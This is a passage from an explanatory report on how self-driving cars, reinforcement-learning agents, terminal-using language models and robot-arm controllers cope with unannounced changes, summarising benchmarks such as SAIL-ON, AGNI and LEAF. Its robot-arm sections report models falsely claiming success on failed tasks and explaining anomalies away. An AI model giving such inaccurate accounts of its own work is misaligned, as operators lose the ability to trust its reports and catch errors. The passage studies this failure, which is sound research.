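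Waymo compiles these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is an independent check. IIHS researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors.

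This is strong evidence that a machine can work for a very long time among unpredictable people with few serious accidents. Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could prove safety by test-driving before releasing the cars, and this record does not refute them. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and built up most of its record afterwards, adding cities one at a time and updating the software as it went. The developers of a mission to another planet cannot collect evidence that way, because there may be only one machine and one attempt.

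The streets were also familiar. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its five cities gets much snow.

In difficult or uncommon situations, a Waymo car can request more information about its surroundings from a person at a remote centre, and the company credits this arrangement with helping it to expand safely. The crash figures therefore describe cars and helpers working together. They also leave out the times a car stops and waits for advice without crashing. Crash figures are a reasonable measure of road safety, but they are weak evidence of how long a car could keep working alone. A blackout in San Francisco left many of the cars stalled.

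### When the mission differs from the tests

More miles on the same streets would not remove these limits. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out, and that for a given input and internal state it is either right or wrong. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random from the surroundings. A failure rate therefore applies to a machine in a particular environment, and the rule of three holds only if the mission presents the same conditions as the tests, in about the same proportions.

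Suppose that a share *u* of the tasks on a mission involves conditions that never came up in testing, and that the machine fails at those with probability *f*. Its overall failure rate is then

(1 − u)q + uf

Testing puts a limit on *q* but gives no information about *u* or *f*. If *q* is 0.3%, *u* is 2% and *f* is 50%, the overall rate is about 1.3%, and the chance of completing 200 tasks in a row falls from 55% to about 7%. Even if testing proved that *q* was zero, the chance would be only 13%.

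When Lei and colleagues changed the conditions without retraining the robots, the average success rate fell to 90%. The robots succeeded every time on two tasks with altered friction, 90% of the time when they had to pour water instead of nuts, and 80% of the time when there was clutter around the block or the towel had an unfamiliar shape. The average failure rate of 10% is more than 30 times the 0.3% bound from the original conditions, and it leaves only a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. Another thousand trials under the original conditions would have halved the bound without revealing these failures.

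The tests also covered only changes that the researchers had thought of. For three larger changes, they gave the robots one to three hours of extra training. The robots then succeeded 100% of the time on two of them and 60% of the time on the third, pouring from a new container. A robot working alone would have to detect that it needed the training.

### Estimating how often something new will happen

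There is a way to estimate part of *u* from a machine's own records. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while working on German ciphers, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose the operators of a delivery robot have recorded 500 interventions and sorted them by cause. Blocked doorways and lost wireless signals appear dozens of times, but 40 causes, such as a wet floor that reflected the ceiling lights, appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next intervention will have a cause not yet recorded is 40/500, or 8%.

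This works because the next intervention should be in much the same position as a record removed at random from the log. The removed record has an 8% chance of being one of the 40, in which case its cause appears nowhere among the other 499. The operators should therefore expect about eight of the next 100 interventions to have causes missing from their log, and there is about an 81% chance of at least one in the next 20.

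This number is useful for deciding whether to withdraw human help, because a repair routine written from the log would not cover those cases. But the estimate will rise if the operators divide causes more finely, because more causes will then appear only once. It also measures how often new problems occur, but not how severe they are. The log contains only problems that led to an intervention, so it misses new problems that the robot handled by itself or that nobody noticed.

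The estimate fails if the robot moves to a new building, because the argument about the removed record assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In a hospital, the robot might meet lifts, trailing cables and patients in wheelchairs. Most of its first interventions there could be of new kinds, so the 8% from the old building is not an upper limit. The operators can start a new log, but it will be least informative in the first weeks, when the robot is most likely to need help.

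Another option is to treat each environment as a single trial. If a robot works well in all 20 buildings chosen at random from those where it might be used, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of buildings where it would fail is 14%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 buildings without a failure. The number of tasks completed in each building does not affect the bound. Lei and colleagues took their juicing robot to one new place, a shopping mall, where it ran for about seven hours without a failure. Counted as a single trial, that result gives an upper bound of 95%.

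Waymo's five cities would give an upper bound of 45% on the chance of failure in a sixth. That is surely too pessimistic for another sunny American city, since plenty of earlier evidence shows that such cities resemble one another, but it may not be for a city with heavy snow. Engineers have no similar places to sample for the first vehicle to enter an ocean under the ice of another world, so they must rely on physics, simulation and whatever margin they can build into the machine.

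## Experiments that change the environment without telling the agent

Researchers can change an agent's environment without telling it, while keeping the task solvable, and measure the drop in its success rate, called the adaptation gap. They may also test a second agent that cannot adapt. If both agents do equally well after the change, the first agent's adaptation mechanism did not help.

*NovGrid* tested a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid with a locked door and two keys, only one of which worked. The agent learned by trial and error to fetch the right key. After 500,000 moves, the researchers switched which key worked, and the agent's performance dropped almost to that of an agent moving at random. It needed about 300,000 more moves to settle into a new routine, and even then it earned less reward than before. A person would probably have tried the other key within a minute, but the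 researchers had deliberately chosen an agent that could only keep learning as before, as a baseline for better designs.

An agent can also miss a change that does it no harm. Balloch (2024) compared eleven exploration methods for reinforcement learning agents in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. In one test, deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shorter route to the goal. Agents using some methods found the shortcut, but others never did. An agent that keeps to the old route still reaches the goal, so its adaptation gap is zero, but a real machine doing the same would waste time and power on every trip.

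### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA funded a much larger series of these experiments under the name SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. The motive was military. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, AI systems had mastered chess and Go but were not good at adapting to changing weather, unfamiliar terrain or an adversary's surprises.

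Until then, as Holder and colleagues point out, the same people had often designed both the agent and the surprises meant to test it, so the surprises were not really unforeseen. DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to build tests, and put a firewall between them. It also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one test. The domains included Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly, the shooting game ViZDoom, and the recognition of images and activities. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of change in three domains and in a separate military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess:

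| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns |
| Other agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Other agents' actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
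| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The type of a change describes where it occurs but is little help in predicting how much harm it will do. A slower opponent would not affect most chess programs, but the new capture rule would ruin nearly any strategy.

A trial began with ordinary games. At a point that the agent could not predict, the evaluators made one change and kept it for the rest of the trial. They did the same with a baseline agent, a strong conventional player that had practised on the same ordinary games but had no method for adapting. They then calculated two scores:

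novelty reaction performance = agent's result after the change / baseline's result before the change

task improvement = agent's result after the change / (agent's result after the change + baseline's result after the change)

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 45% after it. The agent's novelty reaction performance is then 75%, and its task improvement is 0.6, where 0.5 would mean it did no better than the baseline. The evaluators calculated both scores over all the games after the change and again over the first tenth of them. The early scores are more relevant to a machine that will get few attempts. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles based on Angry Birds, similarly distinguishes an agent's success once it has had time to adapt from its success over the whole period, including the early failures.

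*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scoring rule that gives an agent 1 for a successful mission, 0 for a failed one, and 0.5 for detecting the novelty and understanding it well enough to justify aborting. Under this rule, an agent with a valid reason to abort maximizes its expected score by aborting whenever its chance of success is below 50%. The operators of an expensive rover would want it to abort even when its chance of success was well above 50%.

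### Monopoly with hidden rule changes

An early SAIL-ON agent played Monopoly against three standard opponents in trials of 100 games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports that it won 76% of games before any change. The table gives the share of games it won after each kind of change and, in brackets, the share of trials in which it correctly detected the change.

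| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of property or action | 71% (40%) | 65% (47%) | 29% (48%) |
| Different values, such as rents | 70% (90%) | 94% (90%) | 62% (75%) |
| Rearranged board or colour sets | 75% (52%) | 78% (32%) | 82% (32%) |

The agent detected only about a third of the medium and hard rearrangements, yet it won slightly more often than before. It was much better at detecting changed values, but its win rate after those changes varied from 62% to 94%. The agent's design probably explains much of this. It looked one move ahead and judged the result with a formula based on rents, prices and the odds of each dice roll. It could read some of these from the current state of the game, so a change in them could alter its decisions even if the agent did not detect it. This helped little with the hardest new classes of property or action, where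 it won 29% of games and the best competing agent won 43%.

The difficulty grades also predicted the agent's performance poorly. The agent did better on medium changes of value than on easy ones, and it won more often on rearranged boards as the graded difficulty rose. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) notes that researchers estimate complexity differently in different domains, which makes it hard to generalise. A "hard" change in Monopoly is therefore not directly comparable to a "hard" one in Minecraft.

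*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent that was far better at detecting changes. The agent predicts the state of the game after each move and compares the prediction with what happened. For example, a player with $500 who pays the usual $50 fine to leave jail should have $450 left. If the player has $477 instead, the agent can work out that the fine is now $23 and plan with the new figure.

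The outside evaluators tried more than 60 changes on this agent over at least 600 tournaments. The agent detected the change in every trial in eight of the nine categories and in 80% of trials in the ninth, with no false alarms. It missed some changes because it never made the move that would have revealed them. For example, a new rule about developing the green properties has no visible effect until a player owns the whole set.

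The agent's novelty reaction performance ranged from 113% to 152%, but an agent that starts out better than the baseline can score above 100% even when a change lowers its win rate. The score compares the agent's win rate after the change with the baseline's win rate in ordinary games, which was 65%. A score of 113% therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 74%, and in that category the agent had won about 79% before the change.

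The scores were also noisy. The agent played ordinary Monopoly in every category before any change, yet its scores ranged from 122% to 150%. No category's score moved by more than about 10 points after the change, so it is hard to tell the effects of the changes from chance.

Thai and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing the agent with its novelty handling on and off. Turning it on raised the win rate from 76% to 83% for new actions, from 68% to 82% for new relations, and from 73% to 90% for new interactions. However, these were internal tests without SAIL-ON's firewall.

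Holder and colleagues concluded from the programme as a whole that reacting well to novelty did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Several teams taught their agents to identify the type of novelty, but this did not significantly improve adaptation. Because the designers had to keep the tests hidden, outside reviewers found it difficult to verify the results.

### Breaking an assumption that worked

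The designers of a Monopoly agent can list the rules it relies on, but nobody can do this for a language model, which may solve the same task differently each time. Singh and colleagues therefore identified a model's assumptions from its attempts at a task. Their software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), has GPT-5.5 attempt a task eight times by typing commands in a terminal. If at least one attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5 also analyses the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as that a tool will behave in the usual way. AGNI then makes one of these assumptions false without changing the instructions or the test of success.

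AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts without being told of the change. It also rejects the task if a successful attempt shows no sign of adapting, or if any attempt shows signs of cheating.

In one task, the agent had to start a server in the background and then train a small statistical model. Successful runs had used the standard command nohup to start the server. AGNI intercepted this command with a script that blocked it from launching the server, although the server could still be started without nohup. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, stopped using nohup and finished the task. In another, the same model kept trying versions of the blocked command and failed.

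Singh and colleagues built 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each version five times. The table gives their success rates on the original and changed tasks and, in brackets, the adaptation gap in percentage points.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
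| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 to 74.5 (22.5) | 93.2 to 71.7 (21.5) | 88.8 to 79.7 (9.1) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 to 61.9 (32.6) | 65.0 to 39.5 (25.5) | 75.9 to 46.6 (29.3) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 to 74.7 (18.0) | 83.6 to 58.3 (25.3) | 73.8 to 61.4 (12.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 to 74.2 (15.1) | 70.2 to 49.3 (20.8) | 66.0 to 54.0 (12.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 to 29.4 (49.2) | 52.7 to 17.6 (35.1) | 28.0 to 13.3 (14.7) |
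| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 to 35.5 (36.4) | 48.3 to 16.6 (31.7) | 40.0 to 16.6 (23.4) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 to 23.6 (40.9) | 32.4 to 10.3 (22.1) | 21.1 to 6.9 (14.3) |
| Average | 84.1 to 53.4 (30.7) | 63.6 to 37.6 (26.0) | 56.2 to 39.8 (16.5) |

Every model did worse on every set of changed tasks, but scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but lost to it by 12 points on the changed ones. An operator who chose between them using the original scores would have picked the model that performs worse when the environment changes unexpectedly.

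The gap in points can understate the loss for a model that was already weak. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost only 14 points, but that was two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its successes.

Giving a model more time to reason helped in some cases. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at the highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting.

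### Noticing, diagnosing and changing course

When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond, the models recovered an average of 72% of the success they had lost on Endless Terminals, with individual models ranging from 59% to 82%. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed. This could help machines with delayed oversight, because a ground team that can identify the problem may not need to work out the solution as well, but it doesn't help a machine that nobody can reach.

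The models usually had evidence of the change even when they failed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs on the changed tasks. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a way round it in 77.5%, while the figures for Grok-4.20 were 55.3% and 47.1%. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. The models that adapted better took between 1.4 and 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the weakest three took less than one more.

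Even strong models sometimes accepted a wrong result when no error message appeared. In one task, the agent had to count warnings and errors in log files that AGNI had stored in a different text encoding, so the usual search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 flagged the zeros as suspicious but searched again in the same way and reported zero. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

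Diagnosis seems to matter more here than it did in SAIL-ON. When GPT-5.5 changed its strategy after identifying the cause, it completed the task 96% of the time, compared with 68% when it changed strategy without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Some problems may be easier both to diagnose and to solve, so these differences do not prove that diagnosis caused the higher completion rates. The labels for the stages in each run also came from a system based on GPT-5.5, one of the models tested.

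The two sets of results may still be compatible. A Monopoly-playing agent can adapt to a change in rents by updating a number in its formula, and it has dozens more games to benefit from the update. A terminal agent facing a blocked command has to find a different method within a single task. SAIL-ON also required agents to classify novelties in a shared vocabulary, which is a different skill from working out what to fix.

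Other experiments confirm that language models often see useful information without acting on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, another set of tasks, agents in over 90% of attempts saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent might reasonably avoid an answer that looks like cheating, so these results are weaker evidence of poor adaptation than a failure to get round an obstacle would be.

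### Newer models

The newest models in Singh and colleagues' September 2026 study date from the spring and summer of that year. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Neither study included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models of late 2026.

Agents in this test face 96 cases from fields such as finance and health care, and choose one of four actions for each. The best action depends on a hidden rule involving some of the eight measurements in each case. Before answering, an agent can invent cases and see how well each action would do. About halfway through, the rule changes without notice. It stops using one measurement, starts using another, and reverses the effect of a third.

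On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the six models that had learned anything lost an average of 26.9 points on the first eight cases after the change. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, since an agent may have no sign of the change until its answers start to go wrong. But at the end, the models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Agents gave the same account of the rule before and after the change in 36% of the relevant runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 66% of its own.

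When Wang and colleagues kept the rule the same for the whole run, scores rose by an average of 6.2 points. GPT-6 Sol's score barely moved, so changing the rule mid-run had done little to lower it. Forcing the models to test more cases raised the average number of different cases they tried from 34 to 54, but lowered their scores by two points. Giving them the evidence from past cases raised scores by 9.4 points, which suggests that they had been testing the wrong cases.

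### Training on changed tasks

Practice with changed environments might teach an agent to adapt. Singh and colleagues tried this with the small model Qwen3-8B, using 8,000 training tasks derived from Endless Terminals. Ordinary trial-and-error training raised its success rate from 36% to 57% on the original test tasks, but only from 7% to 11% on the changed ones, so its adaptation gap, the difference between the two rates, grew from 29 to 46 points.

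The researchers then replaced half of the training tasks with versions that AGNI had changed. Success on the changed test tasks rose to 28%, or 29% when the model was trained on both the original and changed versions of the same tasks. Next, they made the model label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Training with these labels raised success to 38%.

Rewarding particular habits on top of this added at most one point and could have strange effects. When the model was rewarded for repairing errors and checking its work, it did the checking in 87% of runs but declared the task finished in only 0.3%. Another scheme rewarded new attempts at a fix after a diagnosis, and the success rate fell to 25%.

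Another training method, ECHO, did nearly as well as training on changed tasks, without using any of them. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print after each command. It raised success on changed tasks from 7% to 26%. A model that expects a particular response may more easily notice a different one, although Singh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

These are large improvements for a small model, but after the best training it still failed on more than 60% of the changed tasks from Endless Terminals. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, where replacing half of the training tasks raised success on changed tasks from 2.7% to at most 5%. AGNI also created the changes in both the training and test tasks, so the model may have learned something about the kinds of change AGNI tends to make.

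### From an adaptation gap to a failure rate

In paired tasks, the same model receives the same instructions and has to pass the same test, so any difference in results that isn't due to chance comes from the change in the environment.

Results without such pairs are much harder to interpret. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), models had to collect keys and find an exit in a grid where hazards spread, observations were unreliable and the agent's own movements became less dependable. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 26% to 50% of games, depending on grid size. But these results combine the effects of all these difficulties, and the game's log could reveal when the environment had shifted. The models' ranking also changed with grid size, but this could easily be chance because there were only 50 games for each size.

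An adaptation gap is not a failure rate for the real world, because the researchers choose changes that will hurt. AGNI discards any change that leaves the original solution working, and most changes in a real environment are probably of that kind. If *q* is again the failure rate on ordinary tasks and *u* is the share of tasks that break an assumption, the earlier formula for the overall failure rate becomes

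q + u × adaptation gap

GPT-5.5 failed at 3% of the original Endless Terminals tasks, and its failure rate was 22.5 points higher when the tasks were changed to break an assumption. If one task in 50 broke an assumption, its overall failure rate would rise to 3.45%. The rate would double only if more than one task in eight did.

Novelty matters more for a machine that is otherwise very reliable. With the same gap and an ordinary failure rate of 0.1%, one affected task in 225 would double the failure rate. If failures were independent, the machine's chance of completing 200 tasks in a row would then fall from 82% to 67%. The experiments measure the gap but not *u*, which has to be estimated from records of machines at work.

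The gap could be larger or smaller in a given job. For example, AGNI makes one change at a time, whereas a real environment might have several problems at once, or one that can't be solved. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least four out of five for plausibility, but this is only weak evidence that they are realistic, because GPT-5.5 also invented them.

Terminal agents can also investigate a problem with little effort, for example by rereading an error log. Researchers have to make unannounced changes to a robot arm's environment to find out how well a machine adapts when a failed attempt can knock over the object it was trying to pick up.

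## Experiments on robot arms: which errors occur and which are repaired

A robot that picks things up has to act on properties it cannot see. A camera shows roughly where an object is and which way it is turned, together called its *pose*, but it does not show the far side and may miss clear plastic entirely. Friction, weight, balance and softness are hard to see, so the robot usually has to touch the object to learn about them, which may knock it over. Factory engineers avoid most of these problems by measuring the parts beforehand and presenting them the same way each time, but nobody can do that in a building the robot has never entered.

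### Two kinds of controller

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, usually by imitating recorded demonstrations. The alternative is a *general-purpose model as robot controller*, a multimodal language model that commands the robot directly, for example by sending target positions for the gripper, without training on the task. General-purpose models are much slower. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) timed both on 74 simulated tasks. The median decision took 0.11 seconds for Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 and 31.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

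They also fail in different ways. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several controllers on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Training and practice took place in plain scenes, and testing took place both in plain scenes and in scenes with randomized textures, lighting and clutter. The general-purpose model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

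| Controller | Success in plain scenes | Success in randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone (π0.5) | 85.8% | 40.0% |
| General-purpose model alone | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| General-purpose model that can call a VLA trained on whole tasks | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| General-purpose model that can call a VLA trained only on contact | 95.6% | 98.4% |

The VLA has an adaptation gap of about 46 points, even though only the scene's appearance and clutter changed. The general-purpose model alone has no measurable gap, but it fails nearly half the time in both settings because it is clumsy on contact. In the most successful system, the general-purpose model finds the object and brings the gripper to about 10 centimetres above it. A VLA then takes over for the few seconds of contact, which it was trained to handle from many starting positions. The general-purpose model then checks the result and tries again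 if necessary.

These tests changed what the robot sees much more than how objects behave when it touches them.

### Which actions fail

To find out what went wrong in failed runs, Du and colleagues collected runs in which GPT-6 Astra stated the purpose of each action as it gave the command. One such purpose was to close the gripper around a purple block. The same model, acting as a critic, then compared images from before and after each action with its stated purpose. The researchers analysed 12,163 failed actions from 12 sets of tasks.

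| Type of failure | Example | Share of failed actions | Repaired by the end of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The bowl stays on the table when the gripper rises | 54% | 64% |
| Interference | The forearm knocks over a nearby stack | 22% | 59% |
| Alignment | A plug ends up beside its socket | 16% | 36% |
| Incomplete motion | The arm stops short or the gripper does not open fully | 6% | 68% |
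| Effect | A scraper touches its target but leaves it unchanged | 2% | 30% |
| Choice | The robot presses key 7 after stating that it would press key 3 | 0.2% | 86% |

Three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed, most often because it pinched only a rim, tip or edge, or because it closed beside or above the object. The model had chosen the right object but missed by a small distance. In nearly a tenth of grasp failures, the model continued lifting or carrying although the gripper was already empty.

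GPT-6 Astra repaired 57.7% of all failed actions by the end of the episode. It did well when it could just try again, such as after a missed grasp. Alignment errors were harder to repair because fitting a plug into a socket can require precision of about a millimetre, which is difficult to achieve from camera images alone.

In the earlier example of a 200-step mission with a 1% error rate, repairing 57.7% of errors would raise the chance of finishing alone from 13% to 43%. GPT-6 Astra's error rate was much higher than 1%. On RoboDojo, a set of tasks that accounted for four-fifths of the failures, about one action in ten failed, and an episode had about 50 actions. If errors were independent and every unrepaired one caused the episode to fail, the model would have completed about 12% of the episodes. It completed 22%, probably because errors cluster in the harder episodes.

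Episodes without a failed action succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with one or two and 13.3% for those with three or more. Task difficulty may explain much of this drop, because hard tasks cause both more failed actions and more failed episodes. When each of the 12 sets counts equally, the success rates are 85.7%, 72.0% and 48.5%, so one or two failed actions look considerably less harmful.

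On 400 actions that people also labelled, the critic's verdict on the outcome matched the annotators' first verdict 79% of the time. When the annotators rechecked the disagreements, they accepted the critic's verdict in most of them.

The model's plans may have been unsound even though the share of choice errors was tiny, because Du and colleagues judged each action against its stated purpose. If the model said it would press key 7 and did so, the action counted as a success even if the task required key 3. To find wrong plans, researchers need tasks in which a well-executed but mistaken action fails.

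### Slips and traps

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks for a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. They distinguish *slips*, such as a missed grasp, from *traps*. A robot can usually fix a slip by repeating the action, but in a trap the obvious action fails however often the robot repeats it. One trap is a key that turns only anticlockwise. Another is a thin card that the gripper cannot pick up from a flat board, so the robot has to slide it to the edge first. A third is an empty carton that looks like the full boxes around it but collapses when the robot stacks them on top.

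The instructions never mention the trap. To check each task, the researchers ran two scripted programs. The one with information about the trap completed the task, and the other failed. *LEAF* therefore tests for brittleness on tasks known to be solvable. It does not pair them with trap-free versions, so it cannot be used to measure an adaptation gap.

Each model attempted three variants of every task, or 120 runs in total. It received images from two cameras and readings of the arm's position, and nobody told it whether it was succeeding. If an attempt failed, the evaluator reported the failure and, in 34 of the 40 tasks, put everything back as it had been. The model could then try again with its memory intact, up to three attempts in all.

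| Cause of failure | Runs per model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper misaligned with camera | 9 | 88.9% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Objects disturbed along the way | 30 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 36.7% |
| Usual approach blocked | 12 | 91.7% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Misjudged geometry | 15 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Misjudged physics | 36 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Several traps in a row | 18 | 27.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
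| **All tasks, first attempt** | 120 | 50.0% | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| **All tasks, within three attempts** | 120 | 86.7% | 82.5% | 54.2% |

The two leading models are too close to rank, and the figures for individual causes are based on few runs; their 20% on misjudged geometry, for example, is three successes out of 15. But it is clear that both models usually coped on the first attempt when they could see that something was in the way or out of place, and usually failed when the cause was invisible.

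Only 6.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs were free of errors. In another 43.3%, it made an error and repaired it without a reset. It therefore recovered on its own in 46% of the runs with errors, compared with 38% for Opus 5.5.

Xie and colleagues also trained four robot-specific networks, two of them VLAs, on recordings of successful runs. The best network completed 16.1% of new variants on the first attempt. When the two VLAs were also trained on labelled recordings of failures, they succeeded less often within three attempts.

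### Finding the cause

The leading models could usually fix an error once they knew what it was. Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts at eight of the geometry and physics tasks and gave a fresh copy of each model one more try, with varying amounts of information. Each percentage comes from two rounds on 14 to 18 failed attempts.

| Information given to the model | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
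|---|---|---|---|
| The last attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also how far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

As in the terminal experiments, the models mostly needed to know the cause. Adding detailed instructions could even do harm, because a robot that follows them mechanically adjusts less when something shifts. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 93% to 83% with the added instructions, but that is a difference of only three runs. Sonnet 5.5 failed in more than a third of its runs even after learning the cause, because it also dropped and missed objects more often.

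Models that did not identify the cause of a failure tended to change the wrong thing. In about half of these attempts, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 attributed the failure to a slip and adjusted speed, force or distance. One task used a card with a hidden weight at one end, which tipped off its shelf if the robot slid it out heavy end first. After this failure, the two models slid the card out heavy end first again in 10 of 11 retries. With the empty carton, 15 of 17 collapses were followed by another on the next attempt.

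The hardest trap to diagnose was a nearly invisible lid on a box. Four models made 36 attempts, and the lid was not removed in any of them. In one run, Opus 5.5's gripper stopped about two centimetres higher than commanded. The model mistook the lid for the floor of the box, released the cube and later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified". A fresh copy that had information about the lid lowered its closed gripper to locate the lid by touch, pushed the lid off and finished the task.

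Such false reports were common when the failure was hard to see. In the task with the lid and another with clear end caps on a phone, the models reported success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model had detected something odd and explained it away. Looking again does not help much if the camera cannot show the problem. Instructing Opus 5.5 to check every condition raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it had information identifying the cause.

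The models also undid steps they had already completed. On 13 multi-step tasks, Opus 5.5 did this in 36% of attempts, for example by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid, and GPT-6 Astra did so in about half. They restored everything in at most a third of those attempts, because they seldom rechecked a step after marking it complete.

### Each reset stands for a human visit

The rise in success rate from about 50% to more than 80% within three attempts depends on resetting the scene. The simulator does this instantly, but on a real table a person has to pick up the card and put it back on the shelf. Because a reset is therefore an intervention, Xie and colleagues use first-attempt success as their main measure.

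Opus 5.5 made 102 runs on the 34 tasks that reset. It succeeded at the first attempt in 45 runs and after one reset in 24. The other 33 runs needed two resets each, and it completed 12 of them. In total, it needed 90 resets and completed 81 runs, which is more than one visit per completed run.

The visitor also tells the robot that it has failed, as the evaluator did for the models. A robot that has wrongly reported success will not ask for a visit. It will move on to the next job, and the error may be discovered only when something else depends on the result.

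A reset is much more useful if the robot remembers its earlier attempts. When a fresh copy of Opus 5.5 without memory made each retry, 58% of the 102 runs succeeded within three attempts, compared with 79% when the model kept its full history. So more than half of the improvement after the first attempt came from learning, and the rest came from trying again. In an unknown environment, the learning could carry over to later jobs with the same hidden cause, although *LEAF* tests it only on exact repeats.

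Better instructions may reduce the number of visits. *LEAF-Lite* is a set of five general rules that Xie and colleagues added to the model's instructions. They tell it to:

- test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything it cannot undo;
- look again after every release, and check every goal before finishing;
- recheck earlier steps after completing a new one;
- write down the facts after a failed attempt and change at least one major choice;
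- investigate anything odd instead of explaining it away.

With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, succeeded within three attempts 90.0% of the time, up from 75.0%, and used about 30% fewer text and image tokens. First-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, a difference of six runs that could be chance. The rules therefore mainly made visits more productive, and there is much less evidence that they helped the robot manage without visits. The researchers also wrote the rules after studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so the rules may work less well elsewhere.

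### Misjudged shapes and unfinished searches

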